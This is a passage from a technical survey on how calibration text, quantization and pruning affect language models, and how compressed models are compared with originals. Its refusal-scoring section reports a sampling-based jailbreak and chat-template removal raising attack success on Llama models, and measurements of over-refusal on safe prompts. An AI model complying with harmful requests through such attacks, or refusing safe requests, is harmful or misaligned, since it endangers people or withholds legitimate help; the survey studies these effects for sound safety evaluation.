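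They compared this self-generated text with C4, WikiText, random tokens, and Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, stories and blog posts written by a larger model. The table shows average accuracy for two of the five models. The original Phi-2 scored 65.8% and the original Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.8%.

| Calibration text | Phi-2, AWQ | Phi-2, GPTQ | Phi-2, SparseGPT | Phi-2, Wanda | Llama-3.1-8B, SparseGPT | Llama-3.1-8B, Wanda |
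|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 65.4 | 64.7 | 54.3 | 50.4 | 54.8 | 49.0 |
| WikiText | 65.4 | 64.6 | 53.3 | 49.9 | 52.6 | 49.2 |
| Cosmopedia | 65.3 | 64.3 | 52.3 | 49.4 | 50.9 | 47.7 |
| Random tokens | 64.5 | 64.3 | 50.1 | 47.0 | 47.3 | 44.7 |
| Self-generated | 65.4 | 65.0 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 53.8 | 49.1 |

Self-generated text was best or tied for best in 11 of 12 tests on the three smallest models, but real text did better on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The advantage of self-generated text was clearest with SparseGPT on Phi-2, where 16 self-generated sequences did as well as 128 from C4. A large share of Phi-2's training data was written by another language model, which may be why C4's web pages represent that data poorly.

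The calibration text matters little for 4-bit quantization on these tasks. Replacing C4 with random tokens lowered Phi-2's score by less than a point with AWQ or GPTQ, compared with 4.2 points with SparseGPT and 3.4 with Wanda.

### What average scores hide

Most of these experiments tested commonsense and language understanding. In their 2026 study of high-sparsity pruning, Xu and colleagues also tested code and mathematics, and found much larger effects. The table shows retention for LLaMA-3.1-8B after SparseGPT removed 60% of its weights, using 128 calibration sequences each time. "General" covers trivia questions and predicting the last word of a passage. GSM8K and MetaMath are collections of mathematics problems. The balanced mixture takes a quarter of its sequences from each area.

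| Calibration text | General | Commonsense | Code | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 60.7% | 84.4% | 0.4% | 14.5% | 40.0% |
| GSM8K | 50.8% | 84.6% | 11.1% | 49.1% | 48.9% |
| MetaMath | 46.2% | 81.8% | 19.9% | 52.2% | 50.0% |
| Balanced mixture | 59.7% | 85.3% | 52.3% | 37.8% | 58.8% |

Across these four calibration texts, commonsense accuracy ranges from 65.95% to 68.80%. Commonsense retention differs by only 3.5 points, while code retention differs by 51.9 points. A researcher who tested only commonsense would conclude that the text barely matters, even though the model calibrated on C4 has lost almost all its ability to write code.

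An average over more areas can still hide differences between calibration texts, because gains and losses can cancel out. When Wanda prunes to 60% sparsity, calibrating on C4, Wikipedia, GSM8K or MetaMath gives an average retention between 34.0% and 34.9%, but the results differ by about 7 points on general tasks, 7 on code and 6 on mathematics.

With SparseGPT, MetaMath was the best on average of 15 single sources of calibration text, but the balanced mixture beat it by 8.8 points. Each part of the mixture contributes. Removing the code sequences lowered code retention from 52.3% to 19.9%, and removing the mathematics sequences lowered mathematics retention from 37.8% to 18.6%.

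Some calibration text resembles the tests, which could explain the balanced mixture's lead. GSM8K, for example, supplied both calibration and test problems, though never the same ones. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on benchmarks that were not used to build the calibration sets. The balanced mixture still scored highest, at 64.4%, compared with 56.6% for MetaMath and 44.4% for C4, so similarity to particular benchmarks does not explain the result. The mixture was also the best of the real texts on Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.1-70B.

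A model can generate such a mixture itself. Xu and colleagues prompted each model for encyclopedia-style articles, everyday scenarios, Python functions and mathematics problems, then selected sequences with little repetition and suitable perplexity. With SparseGPT at 60% sparsity, calibrating on these sequences retained 57.1% on LLaMA-3.1-8B, against 46.7% for the unprompted method of Williams and colleagues. On Qwen2.5-7B it retained 75.8%, slightly more than the balanced mixture of real text (74.0%).

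### Why sparsity and SparseGPT increase the effect

The benefit of the balanced mixture grows as SparseGPT removes more weights from LLaMA-3.1-8B:

| Sparsity | Average retention, C4 | Average retention, balanced mixture | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 93.3% | 97.9% | 4.6 |
| 40% | 81.7% | 91.3% | 9.6 |
| 50% | 62.1% | 79.3% | 17.2 |
| 60% | 40.0% | 58.8% | 18.8 |

At 30% sparsity, pruning does little damage, so a better calibration text can't help much. Many of the removed weights probably score low on any kind of text, so the method removes mostly the same weights whichever calibration text it uses. At 60%, it also has to remove weights that some abilities depend on, and the calibration text determines which abilities suffer.

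SparseGPT is probably more sensitive than Wanda because it also uses the calibration text to adjust the remaining weights. Suppose two neighbouring inputs each have an average square of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 in the calibration text. If SparseGPT removes a weight of 0.4 from one input, it adds 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 to the other input's weight, which reduces the squared output error from 0.16 to 0.058. On text where the inputs are the same size but uncorrelated, the same correction raises the error to 0.16 + 0.32² ≈ 0.262, which is 64% higher than with no correction.

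Xu and colleagues suggest this second use of the text as an explanation but note that their results do not prove it. At 60% sparsity on LLaMA-3.1-8B, average retention varied by 18.8 points with SparseGPT and 4.4 with Wanda. Part of this gap may arise because the models pruned with Wanda had so little ability left to preserve. On Qwen2.5-7B, where Wanda does less damage, replacing C4 with the balanced mixture gained 13.9 points with Wanda and 23.9 with SparseGPT.

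The results at 40% sparsity are stronger evidence that SparseGPT and Wanda differ in how much the calibration text affects them, because both retain about 82% of LLaMA-3.1-8B's performance when calibrated with C4. Across seven calibration sets, each drawn from a single source, mathematics retention varied by 21.2 points with SparseGPT and 9.1 with Wanda. Code retention varied by 19.4 points with SparseGPT and 7.4 with Wanda.

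### AWQ with a different source

Lin and colleagues tested whether AWQ depends less on the calibration text than GPTQ, which also adjusts weights to fit it. They quantized OPT-6.7B to 3 bits using either PubMed abstracts or Enron emails, then measured perplexity on unused text from both:

| Method | Calibration text | Perplexity on PubMed | Perplexity on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | PubMed | 32.48 | 50.41 |
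| GPTQ | Enron | 34.81 | 45.52 |
| AWQ | PubMed | 32.56 | 45.07 |
| AWQ | Enron | 33.16 | 44.57 |

Calibrating on text from a different source than the evaluation text raises perplexity by 0.5 to 0.6 with AWQ and by 2.3 to 4.9 with GPTQ. AWQ also needs less calibration text, reaching lower perplexity with 16 sequences than GPTQ did with 192.

This test used one older model at 3 bits and measured only perplexity, but Williams and colleagues also found AWQ less sensitive than GPTQ to the choice of calibration text at 4 bits. On Gemma-2B, average accuracy varied across five kinds of text by 0.6 points with AWQ and 2.0 points with GPTQ.

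AWQ is less robust to changes in calibration text on harder tasks. When He and colleagues replaced WikiText with CodeQA, a set of questions about code, the code generation score of AWQ-quantized LLaMA3-8B rose from 38.7% to 44.6%. The score also depended on the amount of text, falling from 46.4% with 16 sequences to 38.7% with 128. He and colleagues suggest that larger samples may include less suitable passages. This drop is larger than the gain from CodeQA, so some of these differences may be noise.

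### Matching the text to the task

He and colleagues found that calibrating on text about one subject helps preserve a model's performance on that subject but reduces it on others. When SparseGPT pruned LLaMA3-8B to 50% sparsity, calibrating on MathQA questions instead of WikiText gave a higher mathematics score (23.6% against 19.2%) but a lower commonsense score (39.6% against 41.9%). When GPTQ quantized Qwen2.5-7B, calibrating on CodeQA raised the code score from 34.0% to 42.9% but lowered the mathematics score from 35.9% to 32.6%.

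The format of the calibration text can matter too. Commonsense questions with written-out reasoning and answers worked better than the questions alone. With Qwen2.5-7B and AWQ, they even helped in mathematics, where the quantized model scored 51.8%, compared with 47.3% when calibrated on ordinary text.

The calibration language had a large effect on the GPTQ build of LLaMA3-8B, which scored 31.2% in mathematics after calibration on English and 16.7% after Japanese. But on multilingual tests, calibration text in the language of the test gave better results for that language.

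The benefit of selecting individual sequences is less clear. He and colleagues developed COLA, a procedure that first chooses datasets suited to the intended use and adds written-out reasoning where possible. It then runs candidate sequences through the original model, groups them by their activations, and takes the most typical sequence from each group. This is meant to cover many patterns of activation without including unusual examples. With SparseGPT on LLaMA3-8B, COLA scored 44.2% on commonsense tasks, compared with 42.7% for random C4 text and 43.6% for self-generated text. On code, the three scores differed by no more than 0.3 points.

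*Frequency Matters* (Monaco, Cunegatti and colleagues, 2026) describes ZipCal, a method that selects calibration text for its varied vocabulary, without running the model. ZipCal beat random sampling on various pruning benchmarks. It performed about as well as a selection method based on the model's perplexity and was about 240 times faster on average.

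## How do researchers compare a compressed model with its original?

Researchers run both models on the same texts, questions or requests and compare the results. Average scores are the simplest comparison, but two models with the same average can disagree on many individual questions. Comparing answers one by one reveals these disagreements, though some would appear even between two runs of the original model on different hardware. Refusal is harder to measure than accuracy, because a person or a program has to decide whether each reply is a refusal.

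### Perplexity, accuracy and retention

Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log-probability that a model gives each token of a text, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If compression halves the probability of one token and doubles that of another, perplexity stays the same. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) plotted the change for each token of WikiText under four quantization schemes, and it looked like symmetric noise. Any amount of such noise in the log-probabilities would leave perplexity unchanged, even though the generated text would get worse.

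Accuracy suites measure whether the compressed model still answers questions correctly. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) uses a typical set of five tasks, including BoolQ, science questions and sentence completion. The tests are zero-shot, so the prompt contains no solved examples. In most such tests, the software picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, and the model doesn't write an answer. The score therefore may not show that the model has started to ramble or ignore instructions in longer replies.

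Retention puts tasks of different difficulty on one scale, but it can make a badly damaged model look better than it is. On a test with four options, guessing scores 25%. If the original scored 70%, a model that only guesses still retains 36% of that score. Guessing scores zero on programming tasks, which may partly explain why heavily pruned models seem to retain much more commonsense than coding ability.

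### Flips

Suppose the original model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. The compressed model gets 60 of those wrong but answers 55 others correctly that the original got wrong:

| | Compressed model right | Compressed model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 640 | 60 |
| Original wrong | 55 | 245 |

Accuracy falls from 70.0% to 69.5%, and retention is 99.3%. Yet 115 answers, or 11.5%, have flipped.

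Dutta and colleagues showed that this is common. They compressed five Llama-2 and Yi chat models with 6 to 70 billion parameters, using GPTQ at 8 and 4 bits, AWQ at 4 bits, SmoothQuant, LLM.int8() and a 4-bit scheme from the bitsandbytes library. In their main comparison across seven tasks, accuracy changed by at most 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only 8-bit GPTQ, which leaves activations in 16 bits, caused hardly any flips.

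The flip rate depends on the model and the task. The 4-bit bitsandbytes builds flipped 8–16% of answers on MMLU but only 3–6% on PIQA, an easier test of everyday physical reasoning. On the mathematics problems of GSM8K, where the model writes out a solution, the 8-bit and 4-bit bitsandbytes builds flipped 12–30%. Pruning also causes flips. As Wanda removed more of Llama-2-13B's weights, flips on MMLU rose steadily while accuracy barely changed. These figures count only changes between right and wrong answers. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would raise them by 20–40% on multiple-choice tests.

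Compression corrects almost as many answers as it spoils. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin between the probabilities of a model's two most probable options. On MMLU, the average margin for Llama-2-70B-chat was 0.76 when its answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more easily. Quantizing the model with AWQ changed 3.8% of the right answers and 9.5% of the wrong ones. On a question with four options, about a third of the changed wrong answers would become right by chance, and the actual share is usually somewhat higher.

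Whether flips matter to users is less certain. Dutta and colleagues also used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 graded out of ten. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 7.43 and its six compressed builds scored between 6.80 and 7.23, but three builds of the 13-billion-parameter model scored higher than their original. Dutta and colleagues attribute such gains to noise in GPT-4's grading, though it could also explain some of the losses. They also found clear mistakes when they read replies from the compressed 70-billion-parameter models. For example, when asked to list the variables in some equations, both the 8-bit and 4-bit builds included pi, which is a constant. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that this reading was subjective, and describe flips as a warning that behaviour has changed, which may or may not harm a particular use.

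### Paired tests

A flip rate measures how much a model's answers changed, but not whether they got worse. The 115 flips in the example could also be 85 losses and 30 gains, which would lower accuracy by 5.5 points instead of 0.5. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend using McNemar's test, a statistical test introduced in 1947, to tell such cases apart.

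McNemar's test uses only the questions that flipped. If compression made the model neither better nor worse, each flip would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. With b losses and c gains, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

This statistic exceeds 3.84 by chance only about 5% of the time. It is 0.22 for 60 losses and 55 gains, and 26.3 for 85 losses and 30 gains. Kübler and colleagues use an exact version that tests only for more losses than gains. A fair coin tossed 115 times gives at least 60 heads about 35% of the time, but the chance of at least 85 heads is less than one in a million.

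With 60 losses and 55 gains, the compressed model may still be damaged. The standard error of the accuracy difference is about √115 / 1,000, or 1.07 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2.6 points to a gain of about 1.6. Treating the two scores as if they came from different sets of questions would nearly double the standard error, to 2.05 points, and make real losses harder to detect.

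Testing the original and compressed models on more questions gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them. Kübler and colleagues tested versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 25,000 questions. The p-value is the probability of seeing a drop in accuracy at least as large as the one measured if the two versions were equally accurate.

| Version | Change in accuracy, in points | Flips | p-value |
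|---|---|---|---|
| Original, run again | +0.02 | 1.3% | 0.63 |
| Original, on A100 instead of H100 GPUs | +0.14 | 2.7% | 0.92 |
| 8-bit weights | −0.11 | 4.5% | 0.21 |
| FP8 weights and activations | +0.04 | 8.7% | 0.60 |
| Original weights, FP8 attention | −0.79 | 9.0% | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | −1.73 | 12.6% | below 10⁻¹⁴ |

Some answers flip even without compression, because 16-bit arithmetic gives slightly different results when a GPU adds numbers in a different order. The two FP8 versions have almost the same flip rate, but only one lost accuracy. A fixed limit on flips, such as 5%, would have ruled out both. A 2-point limit on accuracy loss would have allowed every version in the table, including the 4-bit one.

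Because only flips affect the test, researchers can save computation by leaving out questions that are unlikely to flip. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 5,604 of the 12,032 questions gave the same result in each of ten runs with random sampling. Without them, the test still included 2,116 of the 2,472 flips that 4-bit weights caused.

### Divergence between output distributions

Divergence measures compare the probabilities that the two models give to every possible next token, so they detect changes too small to alter any answer. If the original gives token v the probability p(v) and the compressed model gives it q(v), the two common measures are

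KL divergence = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v))

total variation = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

Researchers average total variation and KL divergence over many positions in a text. Suppose the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If compression changes these to 0.55 and 0.45, total variation is 0.05 and KL divergence is about 0.005. If it changes them to 0.5 and 0.5, total variation doubles to 0.10, while KL divergence roughly quadruples to 0.020.

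KL divergence is the more common measure, and Dutta and colleagues found that it correlates closely with flips on MMLU (0.98), but total variation is easier to interpret. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with their originals. Each copy and its original received the same text at every position, so an early difference could not affect later ones. The share of positions where the most likely token changed was about equal to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05 and a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of copies. A total variation of 0.05 therefore means that the most likely token changed at roughly 5% of positions.

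No such simple rule exists for KL divergence. The share of changed tokens is roughly proportional to the square root of KL divergence, but the ratio varies fourfold between models and texts. On GSM8K, a few tokens account for much of the divergence, so the same average KL divergence corresponds to fewer changed tokens than on ordinary prose. Comparing KL figures from different models and texts can therefore be misleading. Among pairs of results whose true rates of changed tokens differed by at least 10%, ranking by KL divergence put 11% in the wrong order, compared with 1% for total variation. Neither measure shows whether the changes made the model worse.

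### Scoring refusals

Researchers usually measure refusal by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. Many studies take the requests from AdvBench. Chhabra and Khalili use its first 100 instructions and count an attack as successful if the reply contains no phrase typical of a refusal, such as "I cannot" or "I am sorry".

This keyword matching takes little compute but is often wrong. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a list of 31 phrases with human labels for 200 replies from 32 models. When the list marked a reply as a refusal, it was right 93% of the time, but it missed 41 of the 94 actual refusals, mostly because they were worded indirectly. Each missed refusal counts as a successful attack and raises the measured attack success rate, while a reply that apologises but then gives the harmful instructions can count as a refusal and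 lower it.

Errors in counting refusals by keyword matching would matter less if they were the same for both models, but compression can change how a model phrases its refusals, so the errors may differ. Kadadekar (2026) found in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* that builds that refused less often also tended to open their replies in more varied ways. For one 4-bit build of Mistral-7B, the refusal rates from keyword matching and from a judge model differed by 65 percentage points.

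A judge model is a language model that reads the request and the reply and decides whether the reply complies. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) count a reply as compliant if it gives substantial help with the harmful request, even if it also contains an apology or a warning. They count every other reply as a refusal. Using more than 7,000 human labels, they found that fine-tuned judges with about 7 billion parameters agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as far larger models did.

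Judges can overcount or undercount harmful replies. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that accept spoken requests, the judge called 43 of 500 replies unsafe that people considered safe, and called only 3 safe that people considered unsafe. In Kaya's test, where the first eight tokens of a compliant reply were already in place, the judge found harmful content in 21% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies, compared with 38% according to human labels. With 4-bit quantization, this model's rate of harmful replies rose by 6.2 percentage points according to the judge, 11.0 according to Llama Guard, a safety classifier, and 19.4 according to the human labels. The rate increased by all three measures, but the size of the increase is very uncertain, and Kaya was the only human annotator.

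Agreement between two judges is reassuring but does not replace human labels, because both judges could make the same mistakes. Kadadekar had a second judge relabel 11,470 items, and it agreed with the first on 89.9%. People also disagree sometimes: the two human annotators in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* gave the same label to 90.5% of replies.

### Chat templates and the choice of requests

Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers surround each user message, a format called a chat template. If a harmful request is sent without the template, the model may treat it as ordinary text to continue, and its refusal training may have less effect.

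Chhabra and Khalili attacked Llama-2-7B-chat by changing how it sampled tokens and drawing five replies per request. The attack success rate was 0.6% with the template and 27% without it. Magnitude pruning raised these rates to 1% and 49.6%, so the measured loss of safety depended heavily on whether the template was used. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the template made little difference before compression, when the rates were 5.4% with it and 4.6% without it. Tests with the template are closer to ordinary chatbot use, while tests without it are relevant to people who run the model themselves and control the exact input.

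The wording of the requests also matters. Xie and colleagues point out that AdvBench contains only commands, although models may respond differently to the same request phrased as a question. SORRY-Bench has 440 harmful requests spread evenly over 44 topics, with 20 variations of each request, including slang, misspellings and translations.

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so researchers also measure over-refusal. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote *XSTest*, a set of 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. They labelled replies by hand as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, because models refuse in too many ways for simple automatic scoring. Llama-2-70B-chat fully refused 38% of the safe prompts with its original system prompt (the developer's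 standing instructions to the model) and 14% without it, so a compressed model and its original have to be compared with the same system prompt. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, on XSTest replies, phrase matching agreed with human labels 90.0% of the time and the classifier WildGuard agreed with them 96.3% of the time.

### The BBQ bias test

BBQ tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes when it answers questions. Each question offers an answer that fits a stereotype, an answer that goes against it, and "unknown". In ambiguous questions, the text does not contain the answer, so "unknown" is correct. For example, the text might mention that an older and a younger person applied for a job, followed by a question about which of them is bad with computers. In disambiguated questions, the text also states which person is bad with computers.

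Xu and colleagues, in *Beyond Perplexity*, calculate a separate score for each type:

ambiguous: stereotyped answers / all answers

disambiguated: stereotyped answers / (stereotyped + counter-stereotyped answers)

The ambiguous score can rise even when stereotyped answers make up a smaller share of the answers that name a person. Suppose that on 100 ambiguous questions, the original model gives 12 stereotyped answers, 8 counter-stereotyped ones and 80 "unknown", while the compressed model gives 32, 28 and 40. The score rises from 12% to 32%, but the stereotyped share of answers that name a person falls from 60% to 53%. The main change is that the compressed model answers "unknown" less often when the text does not contain the answer. Random guessing would score about 33% on ambiguous questions, so researchers need to report accuracy and the share of "unknown" answers alongside the bias score.

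### Noise and the 8-bit check

Chat software usually picks each token at random according to its probability, so replies vary between runs. When Kaya sampled two sets of replies from the same original weights, the judge's label differed on 15.1% of requests for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. The label differed only slightly more often between an original and a 4-bit run, on 18.1% and 19.4% of requests respectively.

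Always choosing the most likely token removes this randomness, but it does not make the labels stable. A tiny change in the weights can alter one early token and, through it, the rest of the reply. To measure this effect, Kaya also tested an 8-bit build of each model. These builds have much smaller rounding errors than 4-bit ones and predicted reference text almost exactly as well as the originals. The table compares judge labels on 562 harmful requests, again with the start of a compliant reply supplied. A positive shift means more replies were labelled harmful.

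| Model | 8 bits: labels changed | 8 bits: net shift, in points | 4 bits: labels changed | 4 bits: net shift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | +0.7 | 18.0% | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.1% | −1.2 | 18.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0% | −1.2 | 8.0% | −1.6 |

None of the 8-bit shifts is statistically significant, although up to a tenth of the labels changed. At 4 bits, the two 3-billion-parameter models have almost the same share of changed labels, but only Qwen2.5-3B shifted in a clear direction. Only its 4-bit build replied harmfully to 68 of the requests, and only the original did to another 33. Without the 8-bit build, a researcher might have attributed all the changed labels to 4-bit quantization.

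An 8-bit build is a useful check only if it is close to the original. Kübler and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct lost 0.61 points of accuracy with 8-bit weights and activations, a statistically significant loss. Matched perturbations, which change the weights by as much as 4-bit rounding does but in a different pattern, are a stricter check.

### Other sources of error

Badly damaged models produce incoherent text, which is scored differently by different methods. Toxicity classifiers tend to rate it as harmless. In refusal tests, keyword matching counts it as a successful attack because it contains no apology, while the definition in SORRY-Bench counts it as a refusal because it gives no help. The same damage can therefore make a model look more or less safe, depending on the scoring method. Kaya's judge avoids this problem by labelling incoherent replies separately.

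Limits on reply length can also affect the scores. Kaya stopped replies after 128 tokens, and 85% of those from the 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B reached the limit. Many began with something like a refusal, then started to comply just before the cutoff. Judge and human labels disagreed on 27.9% of replies that reached the limit and 12.9% of those that ended earlier. On a subset of 150 requests, tripling the limit raised the estimated shift from 4.0 to 6.0 points.

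Software errors can look like damage from compression. Kübler and colleagues measured 17.7% accuracy for a 4-bit build of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and 57.2% for the original. When they checked part of the result with different software, the loss was much smaller, so they suspect a bug in vLLM. Repeating a test in a second program can expose such a bug. Running both models in the same program does not rule one out, because the bug may affect only the compressed format.

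Studies often compare methods that save different amounts of memory. Xu and colleagues test pruning at 10–60% sparsity alongside 8-bit quantization with LLM.int8() and 4-bit quantization with AWQ and GPTQ. A 4-bit model takes about a quarter of the original's memory, while one with 50% sparsity takes more than half. If the 4-bit model also behaves more like the original, quantization clearly has the advantage, but if the pruned model does, the reason may be that it was compressed less.

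### What a sound comparison includes

1. The original and the compressed model receive the same prompts, with the same chat template, system prompt, sampling settings and reply limit. Both run in the same software, and the researchers check any surprising result in another program.
2. The researchers publish the method, settings, software version and actual file size of each build, because a label such as "4-bit" does not identify it.
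3. They report losses and gains separately, with a paired test and a range of plausible differences, and correct for the number of tests they run.
4. They include a rerun of the original or a build that is nearly identical to it, so that readers can see how many answers change anyway.
5. They test harmful and harmless requests, and count incoherent replies separately.
6. People check a sample of the labels without knowing which model wrote each reply. Kaya labelled every pair of replies that the judge had scored differently and a random sample of the rest, then weighted the results to represent all the requests. This concentrates the work on the pairs that determine the result, while the random sample shows how often the judge was wrong about both replies.

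## Which capabilities are lost, and what is saved in memory and speed?

Compression damages multi-step reasoning more than the ability to answer multiple-choice questions, and removing half of a model's weights usually does much more harm than storing them in 4 bits. Four-bit storage cuts the file of an 8-billion-parameter model from about 15 gigabytes to 5.4. Pruned files often stay as large as before, although the 2:4 pattern can make a model considerably faster.

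### Knowledge and reasoning

In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) tested seven compression techniques on more than 40 datasets, mainly with the chat versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They removed half the weights with Wanda and SparseGPT, rounded weights to 4 bits with AWQ and GPTQ, and rounded weights and activations to 8 bits with SmoothQuant. The other two techniques are forms of distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate the original.

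Their knowledge score is the average retention on five multiple-choice tests, including MMLU and PIQA. The reasoning score covers two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH-500, and GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

| Build | LLaMA, knowledge | LLaMA, reasoning | Qwen, knowledge | Qwen, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 50% | 83.7% | 40.2% | 90.4% | 79.2% |
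| SparseGPT, 50% | 85.5% | 47.5% | 93.4% | 76.5% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 61.1% | 30.7% | 82.8% | 50.5% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 67.7% | 29.9% | 85.2% | 46.8% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 99.8% | 87.4% | 99.0% | 95.4% |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 99.9% | 81.2% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| SmoothQuant, 8 bits | 97.2% | 87.6% | 99.5% | 97.5% |

On LLaMA, unstructured pruning with Wanda lowered GSM8K accuracy from 76.8% to 19.5% and MATH-500 accuracy from 30.2% to 7.6%. With AWQ, the scores were 73.3% and 22.0%, respectively. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that small errors accumulate over a long chain of reasoning. For example, if compression lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 95%, accuracy on a one-step question falls by only four points, but the chance of getting every step of a ten-step solution right falls from 90% to 60%.

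Correct guesses inflate these knowledge scores. The Wanda build of LLaMA scored 40.6% on MMLU, compared with 61.4% for the original, so it kept only 43% of the original's lead over the 25% expected from guessing. Correcting for guessing in the same way on all five tests lowers knowledge retention from 84% to about 72%. But guessing inflates the reasoning score too. The build's 23.3% on GPQA-Diamond is no better than chance but counts as 70% retention. On the two mathematics tests alone, it retained about 25%, so the gap between knowledge and reasoning remains large.

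Differences between the quantization methods are less certain. The 95% confidence interval for AWQ's reasoning retention on LLaMA runs from 77% to 98%, which includes GPTQ's result.

Qwen lost much less than LLaMA in most of these tests, but pruning it with Wanda in the 2:4 pattern cut its MATH-500 accuracy from 75.6% to 9.2%.

Part of the damage from pruning comes from the default calibration text, C4. Von Rad and colleagues replaced it with training problems from GSM8K, MATH and a set of school science questions. With SparseGPT pruning, this raised LLaMA's accuracy on GSM8K from 36.9% to 55.0% and Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500 from 43.2% to 59.0%. The calibration and test problems came from the same collections, so the gain on other kinds of reasoning may be smaller.

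Calibrating on reasoning text did not consistently help AWQ. GSM8K accuracy rose from 73.3% to 77.9% on LLaMA but fell from 86.6% to 84.5% on Qwen, and MATH-500 barely changed. Better calibration text probably helps less here because 4-bit rounding leaves less damage to prevent. The reasoning text also lowered the quantized Qwen model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, from 79.6% to 54.7%. This is surprising because AWQ seemed robust to its calibration text in earlier experiments.

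### Languages and instructions

Von Rad and colleagues conclude that compression harms multilingual performance disproportionately. But half of their multilingual score is accuracy on BBQ, which is in English. Their results on Global-MMLU-Lite, a selection of MMLU questions in many languages, allow a more direct comparison. The table shows retention for English and average retention across 14 other languages.

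| Build | LLaMA, English | LLaMA, other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 50% | 84% | 72% |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 88% | 82% |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 90% | 88% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 96% | 97% |

Pruning hurt LLaMA more in other languages than in English, while 4-bit quantization affected all the languages about equally. On Qwen, even pruning with Wanda had similar effects across languages, with 92% retention in English and 90% in the others. Each language has 400 questions, so differences of two or three points could be noise.

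Languages with less training text did not consistently lose more accuracy than widely used ones, but some of them had little accuracy to lose. The original LLaMA scored only 35% in Yoruba, ten points above guessing.

The results for instruction following are too imprecise to rank most of the methods. IFBench has 300 prompts with exact requirements for the reply, and the original LLaMA met them on 28.3% of prompts. AWQ matched this score. Wanda scored 20.7%, but the confidence interval for the share of the original score it kept runs from 52% to 94%.

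### Long chains of reasoning

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, which gives errors more time to accumulate. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, tested models of this kind with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, allowing up to 32,768 tokens per answer. Most were Qwen and LLaMA models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 model. The table shows average accuracy for the Qwen models on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming:

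| Model size | Original | AWQ, 4 bits | GPTQ, 4 bits | AWQ, 3 bits | GPTQ, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 48.7% | 47.4% | 46.6% | 32.1% | 38.1% |
| 7B | 63.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 56.5% | 58.8% |
| 14B | 71.9% | 69.9% | 70.3% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| 32B | 74.5% | 73.7% | 72.7% | 71.3% | 69.7% |

At 4 bits, no model lost more than 2.2 points, so 4-bit weights can remain usable for long reasoning. The losses were larger at 3 bits, especially for the smallest model. GPTQ did better than AWQ at 3 bits on three of the four models, whereas AWQ did better in Lin and colleagues' perplexity tests.

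Accuracy fell more on harder problems. On 120 problems from the AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, quantizing the weights to 3 bits lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's score by about 10 points. QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained with reinforcement learning, lost 15. Liu and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning makes models more sensitive to quantization, but one such model is weak evidence.

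They also found that the 4-bit models wrote answers of about the same length as the originals, while the 3-bit models tended to write more. Behaviour can change even when the average length stays about the same. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that in up to 52% of failures, the quantized model reached the right answer partway through and then abandoned it. The tokens whose probabilities changed most included "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", which start a new line of thought.

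### Agent tasks

In *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 12 tasks for agents, which have to plan, call tools and react to the results over many turns. Four-bit quantization lowered scores by 1–3% on tool use and on writing workflows (plans that split a task into steps). It lowered scores by 10–15% on what the researchers call real-world applications. These were text simulations of science experiments, adventure games, planning puzzles and tool use, where the model had to act repeatedly.

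Mistakes probably compound here, as they do in long reasoning, because one bad action changes the situation for every later one. The size of the loss is uncertain because each simulation had only 20 to 90 scenarios.

Compressed models also lost more accuracy when they had to answer in JSON, a strict data format that software can read, than when they answered in ordinary text. Agents often use JSON to call tools, so a test that accepts ordinary text may miss this loss.

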